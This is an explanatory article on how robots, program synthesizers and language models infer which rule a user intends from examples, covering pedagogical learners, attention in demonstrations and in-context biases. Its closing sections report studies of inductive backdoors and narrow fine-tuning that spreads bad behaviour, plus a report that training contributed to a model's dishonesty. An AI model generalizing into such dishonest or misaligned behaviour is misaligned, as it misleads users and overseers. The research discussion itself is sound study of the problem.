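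Ouyang and Frank then gave the examples to a literal learner and a pedagogical one. Each learner chose between the right rule and two similar ones. When the right rule was "five digits", for example, the alternatives were "any five characters" and "any number of digits". In the most favourable comparison, the literal learner's accuracy was 0.25, below the 0.33 expected from guessing, and the pedagogical learner's was 0.8. With other settings there was no difference. This shows that people's choices of examples contain usable information, but real systems have to choose among far more than three rules.

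### Systems tested with people

Later studies let people teach such systems interactively. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), 48 Mechanical Turk workers had to get a robot to reproduce patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. After each symbol they placed, the robot showed its best guess among 17,976 possible programs. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogical robot than with a literal one, and 77% found the pedagogical robot easier. Some discovered that marking opposite corners was enough to show it the size of a pattern, whereas the literal robot also needed pebbles around the outside.

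Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the idea on 350 regular expressions for strings of 0s and 1s. When participants could give only matching strings, they succeeded in 57 of 60 tasks with the pedagogical system and 29 of 60 with the literal one. Some blamed themselves for the literal system's failures. One participant, who had successfully taught the pedagogical system the same expression, asked, "Am I doing something wrong?" But 26 of the 30 participants were graduate students, and 13 had used regular expressions for at least two years, so this is weak evidence about non-experts.

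When participants could also give strings that did not match, they succeeded almost every time with both systems, although the pedagogical one still needed fewer examples. The email calculation suggests why the pedagogical system's advantage shrank. If a user with the narrow rule in mind could mark the email without a deadline as "not urgent", that user could also give an example that rules out the other rule. Users would then choose the short deadline email with probability ¼ under either rule, so that choice would not help the system tell the rules apart.

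These comparisons may also overstate how useful pedagogical reasoning is in practice, because the literal systems picked at random among the programs that fit the examples. Most practical systems have a better inductive bias than random choice. Pu and colleagues gave a competing system a handmade preference for patterns with few chickens and pigs. With a simulated teacher, that system needed 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 3.34 for the pedagogical system.

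Exact pedagogical reasoning is also slow, because it has to compare every rule with every possible example. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) avoids this by training two neural networks together. One generates examples for a rule, and the other infers rules from examples. The pedagogical calculation, applied to a small sample of rules, selects the most informative of the generated examples, and both networks train on those. Eleven people taught the resulting system a wider range of regular expressions, giving up to ten examples for each. It found the right expression 66.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a literal model and 58.7% for a model trained on human-written examples. The difference between 66.1% and 58.7% is within the margin of error. Even the best system failed on about a third of the expressions, although users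 saw its guess after every example.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

Suppose the user in the email calculation wants the broad rule but marks only typical emails, all of which mention a deadline. Someone who wanted the narrow rule would be just as likely to mark those emails, so the examples don't show which rule the user wants. The literal learner correctly keeps the probability of each rule at ½. The pedagogical learner doubles the odds of the narrow rule with every example, so the wrong rule's probability reaches 89% after three examples and 97% after five. This is a realistic risk because non-experts tend to choose clear, typical cases. Ouyang and Frank suspect that mislabelled examples could be particularly damaging for a similar reason, since the system is designed to treat every example as helpful.

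Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that one kind of mistake about the user is never better than the other. Let *U*(human, robot) measure how well the two do together. The human either acts normally or teaches, and the robot is either literal or pedagogical. Then:

U(teaches, pedagogical) ≥ U(teaches, literal) ≥ U(acts normally, literal) ≥ U(acts normally, pedagogical)

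The first inequality holds because the pedagogical robot is the best response to someone who teaches. The second holds because teaching means adapting to the literal robot, and the third because the literal robot is the best response to someone who acts normally. So a robot that mistakes normal behaviour for teaching does at least as badly as one that mistakes teaching for normal behaviour.

They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 Mechanical Turk workers moved across a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, and the robots had to infer from a worker's route which colours were safe. Some workers earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they also earned that person's points.

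The pedagogical robot was less accurate than the literal one when workers were not trying to teach, and no more accurate when they were. It was more accurate than the literal robot with simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly. One reason for the difference is that, for only 70% of the workers who were trying to teach, the teaching model described their behaviour better than a model of normal behaviour did. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the pedagogical robot was still more accurate in simulations with the same mixture of people. Giving it a model that predicted people's routes more accurately did not help either. A model can improve by better predicting routes that only one set of safe colours would produce, but the robot needs better predictions for routes that several sets could explain.

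Workers in the grid experiment never saw what the robots had inferred from their routes. In the more successful experiments, people who taught the pattern and regular-expression systems saw a new guess after every example and could respond to it. This difference probably matters, and a user who marks three emails and closes the settings page is closer to the position of the grid workers. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be the better choice if people find them easier to teach.

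## Did the user forget to show it, or not care?

When part of a task varies between demonstrations, the demonstrations alone often cannot show whether the person doesn't care about it or cares but was concentrating on something else. Cakmak and Thomaz told their teachers to vary every feature that didn't matter, so that the robot could learn from the variation what to ignore. But people who guide a robot's arm also vary features they do care about, because they cannot control everything at once.

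Suppose someone guides a robot arm five times to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered desk. They concentrate on keeping the cup level and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes their laptop at distances of 10, 40, 25, 55 and 20 cm. When the robot later works alone, it keeps the cup level but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a case like this to argue that a robot needs a model of the person's attention as well as their preferences.

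### Caring and attending

A common way to learn from demonstrations is to give every possible movement a score. The robot multiplies each feature of the movement by a weight for how much the person cares about it, and adds up the results. It assumes that people demonstrate high-scoring movements more often than low-scoring ones, and usually also that they are equally careful about every feature. Merker and colleagues drop the last assumption. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates the movement τ is

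P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the movement's value on feature *i*, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how well they attended to it while demonstrating.

Suppose the cup is either level or tilted, and either far from the laptop or near it, so only four movements are possible. Level and far each count as 1, and tilted and near each count as 0. All three people in the table care about a level cup and attend to it (θ = 2, β = 1), so they differ only in how they treat the laptop.

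| Person | θ for laptop | β for laptop | Level, far | Level, near | Tilted, far | Tilted, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | 2 | 1 | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Cares but does not attend | 2 | 0 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Attends but does not care | 0 | 1 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The last two rows are identical, and would be for any numbers, because the term βᵢθᵢφᵢ is 0 if either βᵢ or θᵢ is 0. Every movement, and so every set of movements, therefore has the same probability for the inattentive person as for the indifferent one. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely after any number of demonstrations.

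Partial attention causes a similar problem, because only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probabilities. A half-attentive person (β = ½) with a weight of 4 behaves exactly like a fully attentive person with a weight of 2. A standard method, which assumes equal attention to everything, would assign both inattentive and indifferent people a weight of 0 for the laptop.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that behaviour alone does not determine how much of it comes from what a person wants and how much from the way they pursue it. Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, and neither does preferring simple explanations. Inferring what they want also requires an assumption about them that doesn't come from their behaviour.

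Researchers who study travel choices have the same difficulty. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) analysed a survey in which 368 British rail and bus commuters each made ten choices between three trips that differed in fare, travel time and four other respects. A widely used model, which assumes that everyone who considers the fare gives it the same weight, estimated that 44% ignored it. When Hess and colleagues let the weight vary from person to person, the estimate dropped to zero and the model fitted the choices better. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the estimate dropped from 39% to 16%. The first model had apparently counted many people who cared a little about the fare as people who ignored it. Even people who do ignore something may still care about it. According to *How do Design Characteristics Affect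 Respondent Engagement?*, which concerns health surveys, some people skip an attribute only to simplify a complicated choice.

### Finding the neglected feature

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot gets the extra information by asking the person to pay attention to a particular feature. It first has to work out which feature to ask about.

It starts with a list of features, some of which have nothing to do with the task. In one version of the coffee task, the list contains the cup's tilt, its height above the table and its distance from the laptop, a person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. A language model, GPT-5.2, then filters the list. It is instructed to judge whether a typical person would expect that ignoring a feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject the feature if the answer is unclear. Without this filter, the robot would ask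 about the apple, because the cup's distance from it also varies a lot.

The robot then calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the *n* demonstrations:

σᵢ² = Σⱼ (φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)² / (n − 1)

The laptop distances of 10, 40, 25, 55 and 20 cm have a mean of 30 cm and a variance of 1,250 / 4 = 312.5. Someone who aimed for 40 cm every time might produce distances of 38, 42, 40, 41 and 39 cm, with a variance of 2.5.

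Whether a variance is high depends on the feature and the task, so the robot needs something to compare it with. Merker and colleagues simulated people who attended to every combination of features. Four features have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each feature is in eight of them. For each combination, they generated 20 demonstrations, drew 10 of these at random and calculated the variance, repeating the draw 500 times in all. This produced two reference distributions per feature, one for people who attend to it and one for people who don't.

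With these distributions, the robot can calculate how probable the observed variances would be if the person had neglected only the laptop, only the cup's tilt, both, and so on. It then picks the most probable set of neglected features. Suppose the laptop's variance is nine times as likely if the person neglected it as if they attended to it, while each of the other variances is four times as likely if the person attended to that feature. If all sets were equally probable beforehand, neglecting only the laptop is nine times as probable as neglecting nothing, and four times as probable as neglecting both the laptop and the tilt.

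High variance still does not show whether the person cares, so the robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. Someone who concentrates on the laptop may neglect the cup, so the robot assumes a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else in the first set of demonstrations, and the reverse in the new set. It then looks for the weights θ that best explain both sets together.

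In the four-movement example, someone who cares about the laptop and now attends to it keeps the cup far away 88% of the time, while an indifferent person still does so 50% of the time. Three new demonstrations that all stay far away would be about 5.5 times as likely from the person who cares. This calculation assumes that the person attends to the laptop when the robot asks.

### Tests in simulation and with a real arm

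In simulation, each artificial person gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more about the features the robot asked about. The robot learned the right weights faster with this method than when it asked about random features. With one neglected feature, it did almost as well as a robot that knew which feature that was. The size of the advantage depended on which feature or pair of features was neglected. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because movements that were good on the other three features often stayed low anyway. The artificial people followed the attention model exactly, so these results do not show how well the method detects neglect in real demonstrations.

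The study with a real arm did not test detection either. Its 12 participants were not complete novices; they rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average. Each taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the correct one. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance from a person and the distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured the change in the robot's performance, on a scale where the best and worst test movements are 1 point apart.

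Performance rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no information and by 0.016 when it showed its own movement. The differences between explanations and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but the improvement was small. Much of it came from the assumptions about attention. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, performance after explanations fell by 0.017. When it applied the attention weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So the explanation helped mainly by justifying the assumption that the person had attended to the laptop, and the new demonstrations were not clearly better in themselves.

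Most participants who received an explanation reported emphasizing the feature it named, whereas those who had watched the robot's own movement often misidentified the problem. But after an explanation, participants' average distance from the laptop hardly changed, and they differed more from one another both on that distance and on the features the robot had not named. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The scoring treated a greater distance as better, so the first group scored worse for a sensible interpretation. Detection could have a similar problem. Someone who only wants the cup at least 20 cm away might pass the laptop at 25 cm once and at 60 cm the next time, and the robot would count this variation as neglect.

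The explanations did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred to watch the robot's movement first, and two preferred a plain request.

The study tested whether people can make up for inattention, but not whether the robot can recognize that someone doesn't care about a goal. The experimenters told participants all four goals, including staying away from the laptop, and reminded them before each condition, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to any of them.

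### Choosing between two movements

Asking for more demonstrations makes someone repeat a task they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot therefore showed two movements and asked which one the person preferred.

The robot infers its initial beliefs about the weights from the demonstrations, and some are misleading. For example, it may have concluded that the laptop doesn't matter. Standard methods start from these beliefs, so they use their first few questions to undo the mistakes. Merker and colleagues correct the beliefs before the first question, using the detection method's and the language model's classifications of each feature.

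| Classification | Example | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Shown well | The cup's tilt | Keep what the demonstrations implied |
| Neglected | Distance from the laptop | Start again, with no weight favoured over another |
| Irrelevant | Distance from the apple | Assume a weight close to zero |

These corrected beliefs are the robot's informed prior, a bell curve over the possible weights with a mean and a precision (the inverse of the variance) for each feature. The correction keeps the mean and precision for features that were shown well and sets both to zero for neglected ones. For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero and assigns a precision that increases with how consistently the language model rejects them.

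The robot then picks the pair of movements whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. Most of that uncertainty is now about the laptop, so the two movements tend to differ in their distance from it, which makes them a distinguishing example. The robot can also add an explanation that asks the person to focus on that distance. The attention model then gives the probability that the person prefers movement A to movement B:

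P(A) = exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(A)) + exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(B))]

Suppose a person's weights are 2 for a level cup and 1 for distance from the laptop. Movement A scores 0.5 for level and 0.9 for distance, and movement B scores 0.9 and 0.3. With β = 1 for both features, A's total is 1.9 and B's is 2.1, so the person picks A 45% of the time. If the explanation makes them consider only the laptop, they compare 0.9 with 0.3 and pick A 65% of the time. An answer based only on the laptop is better evidence that they care about it, but doesn't show how much tilt they would accept to keep the coffee away from it.

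Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, carrying coffee near a laptop and carrying a sharp utensil near a stove. They tried 20 combinations of task and neglected features. Compared with the standard method, the informed prior improved performance by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the simulated person had neglected both the distance from a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them.

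Explanations helped less consistently. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as the weight on the laptop feature grew, the others had to shrink. The answers could not correct this because they ignored the other features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature, but they have not tested this.

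Another 12 people watched the movements on a screen and answered questions about the coffee task. They answered 10 questions for each of two neglected features in each of four conditions. The informed prior and the explanations each improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, by similar amounts, and the two together worked much better than either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, a trade-off these answers leave out.

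Choosing was physically much easier than demonstrating. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among those in the earlier study who had guided the arm after an explanation. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups.

As in the earlier study, participants knew all four goals, and the robot was given the neglected feature. A simulated person supplied the initial demonstrations. The results are good evidence that people can answer well-chosen questions, but they don't show whether the robot can choose its questions well when the demonstrations come from real people.

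### A preference that is not on the list

Both methods need a list of candidate features. If the user cares how close the cup comes to a painting but the painting isn't on the list, the robot calculates no variance for it and doesn't ask about it.

A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that estimates a single β for all of the person's behaviour. If someone keeps pushing the cup down towards the table and the robot has no feature for height, no choice of weights explains the push well, and the estimate of β drops. The robot can then learn less from the push, or from a demonstration it cannot explain. But Bobu and colleagues note that the available features may happen to explain the person's behaviour fairly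 well, and the missing feature then looks like slight carelessness.

Other systems use language models to extend the list. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a model the person's demonstration and the robot's own best movement, and asked it which missing feature would explain the difference. This can work only if the demonstration reflects the preference, so it is unlikely to recover a feature the person neglected.

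A user's words can help show which details matter to them. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the robot should stay away from, and marks which parts of the scene matter. The robot performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that also used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the user types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system can then add the laptop to its list of what matters, extend that entry to all electronics and remove an irrelevant bowl.

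All of these systems rely on a language model to judge what people usually care about. That works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges. The relevance filter in both studies by Merker and colleagues has the same weakness, since its prompt asks about a typical person. If the bowl on the desk is an heirloom, the filter will probably still remove it, and the later method will then assume the user gives it almost no weight. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter. This would help the bowl's owner only if the robot asked before the filter ran, and some people might not have formed a preference yet.

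### A feature that never varied

Low variance can mislead too. Suppose the laptop stood in a far corner during all five demonstrations, and the cup passed it at 80, 81, 79, 80 and 80 cm. The variance is 0.5, even lower than for the person who carefully aimed for 40 cm. The detection method would tend to classify the distance from the laptop as well shown, although the demonstrations don't show what the person would do with a laptop in the way.

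Merker and colleagues say that demonstrations can be incomplete partly because some features stay constant, but their method still treats low variance as a sign of attention. The reference distributions do not correct for this, because they come from movements with many different starting points and goals. The simulations could not reveal the problem, since every neglected feature in them was free to vary. In the follow-up, the robot would keep whatever it had inferred about the laptop, and its explanations would direct the person's attention to other features. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that classification errors carry over into the informed prior, but they examine the opposite error, in which the robot discards what it has learned about a feature that the person had shown well.

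A better test would compare the observed variance with the variance that was possible in that room. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar principle to a robot whose designer scored grass and dirt paths but never thought of lava. The robot considers all the scoring rules that would have led to equally good behaviour in the designer's test environment, which had no lava. Rules that penalize lava fit as well as rules that don't, so the robot stays uncertain about lava and avoids it as a precaution. Similarly, a robot that had only ever seen the laptop in the corner should stay uncertain whether the user cares about it, because people who care and people who don't would have produced much the same five movements.

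Another option is to create the missing variation. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) describes a method that looks for the smallest change to a scene, such as a different colour for one object, that would have made the robot act more like the user. It then shows the user the altered scene to find out whether the change matters to them. The method starts only after the user judges that the robot has failed, so it cannot help with errors the user hasn't noticed.

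## How do systems choose among rules that fit?

When several rules fit a user's examples, a system's inductive bias determines which one it chooses. A program synthesizer, software that writes programs from examples, follows a ranking that its developers built in. A language model relies on patterns in the human-written text it learned from. This makes it good at guessing common intentions, but its choice is harder to inspect than a synthesizer's. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a set of examples, can also change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

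### Ranking programs by simplicity

A synthesizer looks for programs that reproduce every example, ranks them, and runs the one ranked first. The simplest way to rank them is by length, with the shortest first.

The statistical argument for choosing a short program is that there are few of them, so one that fits all the examples is unlikely to do so by luck. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of giving the right answer on a random example. Its chance of fitting ten random examples is then (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If programs are strings of 0s and 1s, there are fewer than 64 programs with up to five digits, so on average fewer than 0.07 wrong ones will fit all ten examples. There are about two million programs with up to 20 digits, and about 2,000 of those will fit, so a long program that fits may well do so by luck.

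This argument assumes that the examples are random, but people don't choose examples at random. A rule's length also depends on the programming language, so "return the fourth element" could count as simpler than "return the last element".

The rule a system chooses can depend heavily on the details of the cost. For example, a user wants the three digits before the final four in a phone number, and the only example is 425-706-7709 with the output "706". The first cost in the table is one point for each part of the program, such as an operation, a position or a piece of fixed text. The second adds three points to this for each character that the program supplies instead of copying from the input.

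| Program | Cost by parts | Cost with a charge for fixed text | Result for 212-555-0147 | Result for 1-212-555-0147 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write "706" | 1 | 10 | 706 | 706 |
| Take the second number | 2 | 2 | 555 | 212 |
| Take the second-to-last block | 3 | 3 | 555 | 555 |
| Take everything between the first hyphen and the last | 5 | 5 | 555 | 212-555 |

The system picks the program with the lowest score. If the score counts only the number of parts, that program writes "706" in every row. Adding a penalty for fixed text corrects this, and the system now picks a program that takes the second number. That program works until the column contains a phone number with a country code. The program the user wanted scores just one point higher.

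Developers can adjust how the system scores programs until the ranking suits most of the tasks people bring to it. But no scoring suits everyone, because another user might want the same code in every row. Two programs can also get the same score. For "Rashid, R.", the program that takes the initial of the first name is as long as the one that takes the initial of the last name, so the system needs another way to choose between them.

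Language models can also write explicit rules, and they don't always choose the simpler one. *ABD* (2026) gave models ten small artificial worlds, made up of objects and links between them, and a general law with exceptions. The models had to write a formula that identified the exceptions. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a formula of size 8 that covered any object with a link to *at least one* object of a certain type. Gemini 3 wrote a formula of size 22 that required a link to *exactly one*. Both formulas were valid in all ten worlds, and the longer one scored slightly better there. But it failed in three of five new worlds, where some objects had two or more such links.

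Seven of the nine formulas for that task were valid in the original worlds but failed in new ones. Formulas scored higher for fitting the ten worlds more closely, and the longer formula did so by relying on a coincidence. *ABD* picked the task to illustrate this problem, so seven in nine is not a typical failure rate.

### Testing which feature a prompt teaches

A few-shot prompt gives researchers no explicit scores for the candidate rules, but they can still find out which rule a language model's answers follow. They write examples that fit two rules equally well, then test the model on cases where those rules disagree.

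In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature two versions of GPT-3 followed when either of two could explain the labels. In one prompt, every text labelled "1" was a positive film review and every text labelled "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on the reviewer's opinion or on the subject. To separate the two, the test cases included positive restaurant reviews. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight per label. The researchers tested three sets of examples for each pair of features, using 1,200 cases on which the two features gave opposite labels. A model with no preference would follow each feature 50% of the time.

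With reviews, both versions of the model strongly favoured opinion over subject, length, final punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". Neither showed a clear preference with online comments that could be toxic or not. With pairs of sentences, the two versions drew different rules from the same examples. The original, davinci, tended to use surface features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while text-davinci-002, which had also learned to follow instructions, favoured the standard task of saying whether the first sentence implies the second.

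Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the less usual feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed that feature on sentence pairs. "Meaningful labels" are words such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1. In the last column, half of the 16 examples were distinguishing examples that contradicted the standard task.

| Feature the user wants | Ambiguous examples only | Meaningful labels | Written instruction | Half the examples distinguishing |
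|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Which sentence is longer | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Whether the sentences share words | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

A program synthesizer can eliminate a rule after one correct distinguishing example, but the last column shows that text-davinci-002 still followed the standard rule about 60% of the time after eight of them, when the user wanted it to go by length. Examples influence a language model's output, but a strong enough bias from earlier training can outweigh them. Meaningful labels worked better than distinguishing examples when the feature was the type of text, but they did not help with length or shared words.

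These models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones would do. The results still explain why a user's correction may have no visible effect.

### People and models on the same ambiguous tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) compared models with people on a set of tests called AmbiBench. Each sentence in the tests had two features, either of which could determine its label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The tests used six such features, in three pairs, and the labels were just X and Y.

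In the main comparison, 96 people recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies, each labelled 20 sentences and saw the correct label after every answer. The models received the same kind of sequence. The features varied at random, so the ambiguity disappeared quickly. After one example, a single rule about the wrong feature still fits, and each further example has a 50% chance of eliminating it, so only one sequence in 16 is still ambiguous after five examples.

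The best models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, were more accurate than the human participants. Other models did about as well as people or worse, and all of them fell well short of a perfect learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best models' performance superhuman, because participants may have been tired or distracted after 20 sentences. The examples were also random, so the result doesn't show how well models handle the more uniform ones that users choose.

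Another test gave one example of each label and an instruction with the crucial category removed. This was not enough information to identify the right feature, so about half the answers should have been correct. But when the hidden feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", people were right every time. They apparently assumed that the "not" was what mattered. The models did not show this bias. Only 84 people took part in the tests with instructions, which covered six features and two kinds of instruction, so this perfect score comes from a handful of answers.

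Training can improve how a model handles ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous sequences from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and was more accurate over the first eight examples. Training on similar sequences in which only one feature varied did not help, so the model needed ambiguous examples to learn how to resolve them.

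Even accurate models often could not name the rule they were following. After 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the missing category. The models sometimes named religious leaders and proper nouns correctly but had trouble with the other features. A model that labelled sentences correctly could therefore have given the wrong rule to a user who asked for an explanation.

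Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case, in which an employee wants commands that create online storage for different people and gives text-davinci-002 two examples. By chance, both people have Japanese names and both commands place the storage in Japan. When the next person had a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes switched to one that matched the name. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a name of the new origin with storage in Japan almost completely fixed the problem for other names of that origin. But a user would first have to notice a single wrong setting in a long command.

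### Copying, translating and knowing when to stop

Ordinary-looking examples can be ambiguous. One of the English-to-French examples in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) is "menu: menu", which is a correct translation but also fits the rule "copy the word". Adding "soldier: soldat" would rule out copying. Similarly, "let: let" fits both copying and changing a verb into the past tense, and "Jupiter: Jupiter" fits both copying and capitalizing. Someone who starts with short, familiar words could easily choose an ambiguous example like these.

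The choice of examples still matters with larger models. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, clearer examples worked better both for a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and for one with 235 billion.

A model can also identify the right rule and then apply it where it doesn't belong. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a test for this, called FakeContext-Bench. Each prompt contains examples of an artificial rule, followed by a question that the model should answer according to the real world. The main measure is

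Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C)

where N_R counts the answers that match reality and N_C counts those that match the artificial rule. If 60 answers match reality, 30 match the rule and 10 match neither, the rate is 60/90, or 67%. An ordinary user can run into the same problem. Three examples of informal replies to friends teach a style, but they don't show whether the assistant should use it with a landlord.

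### Common intentions and personal ones

A language model learns to continue text that people wrote. In that text, reviews are sorted by opinion far more often than by final punctuation, and a list that pairs English words with French ones is usually a list of translations. By learning these patterns, the model also learns what people usually mean by a few examples. Its bias therefore often favors the rule the user intended, even though nobody wrote a ranking of the possible rules. This explanation is plausible, but Si and colleagues did not establish how the biases they measured arose during training.

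The same explanation shows where the bias will fail. Suppose 100 people each mark the same three emails as urgent, all of which come from the manager and mention a deadline. Ninety of them care about deadlines and ten care about the manager. A system that has learned these proportions chooses the deadline rule because it is the best single guess, so it is wrong every time for the ten who care about the manager.

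The error can also be hard to see. Suppose one of the ten receives 200 emails, and the two rules disagree about four of them. If this person checks ten emails at random, the chance of missing all four is about 81%. The model's success on the other 196 may make the person less likely to check again. Whether this happens with real personal assistants depends on how unusual people's preferences are.

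### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Examples in a prompt affect only the answers the model gives with that prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, so its effects can appear in any later conversation.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. For instance, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

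At least two rules fit the training examples: using old names for birds and otherwise answering normally, or answering everything as a nineteenth-century writer would. All the examples were about birds, so none of them could distinguish the two.

A few old names could quickly point to a nineteenth-century writer. If such a writer uses the old name 90% of the time and an ordinary modern writer uses it 10% of the time, each old name multiplies the odds of the nineteenth-century writer by nine. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, the probability is about 7% after two names, 42% after three, 87% after four and 98% after five. A modern writer who uses old names only for birds would fit the examples just as well, so the names cannot rule out that explanation. It becomes less likely than the nineteenth-century one only if the model gives such a writer a low probability to begin with, and few modern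 texts use old names only for birds.

Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but a similar shift can happen without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues found in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that about ten facts about one historical figure in a prompt were enough to make a 70-billion-parameter model identify as that person and answer unrelated questions differently.

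Selecting a persona, meaning a kind of writer the model already knows, can't fully explain how models generalize from examples. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show particular traits, either with sample answers or by rewarding answers that showed the trait. The side effects of the two methods were related but clearly different, with a correlation of 0.42. They should have been much the same if both methods simply selected the same persona.

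The bird-name effect also seems fragile. A 2026 reply to Betley and colleagues reported that it fades after simple changes to the training prompts. This is consistent with earlier work on models that learn bad behaviour from narrow examples and then behave badly elsewhere. Hunter and colleagues report that two 2025 studies, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, found that the bad behaviour spreads less if the training prompts openly ask for it. A bird question that asks for the name used in 1838 would work on the same principle, because the old name is then the correct answer and training on it would do less to change how the model answers other questions.

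Researchers, not lay users, built these training sets, some of them specifically to produce surprising effects. The results show that narrow examples can have broad effects, but not how often a non-expert's examples would. A released model has also shown such effects. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic dropped training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, which it had used for Claude Opus 4.7, after finding that this training had contributed to dishonesty.

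### Why small changes can spread

A common precaution is to change the model as little as possible, by using few training steps or penalizing large changes. A simple calculation shows why this may not keep the effect local.

Suppose an email system has one weight each for manager, deadline and shortness. It adds up the weights of the features an email has and flags the email if the total is high enough. The user corrects one email that has all three features, and the system has to raise that email's total by 3. If size is measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the weights, the smallest change adds 1 to each weight and has a size of √3, or about 1.7. Adding 3 to the manager weight alone would also work, but that change has a size of 3.

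| Email | Rise after the smallest adjustment | Rise if only the manager weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, deadline, short | 3 | 3 |
| Colleague, deadline, short | 2 | 0 |
| Colleague, short | 1 | 0 |
| Manager only | 1 | 3 |

For a user who cares only about the manager, the smallest adjustment is the wrong one. It raises the total for colleagues' emails, while the larger adjustment leaves them alone. In general, if a correction changes the total for email *x*₁ by *r*, the smallest adjustment changes the total for any other email *x* by

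r × (x · x₁) / (x₁ · x₁)

The dot product *x* · *x*₁ counts the features that the two emails share. Only an email that shares no features with *x*₁ is certain to stay the same.

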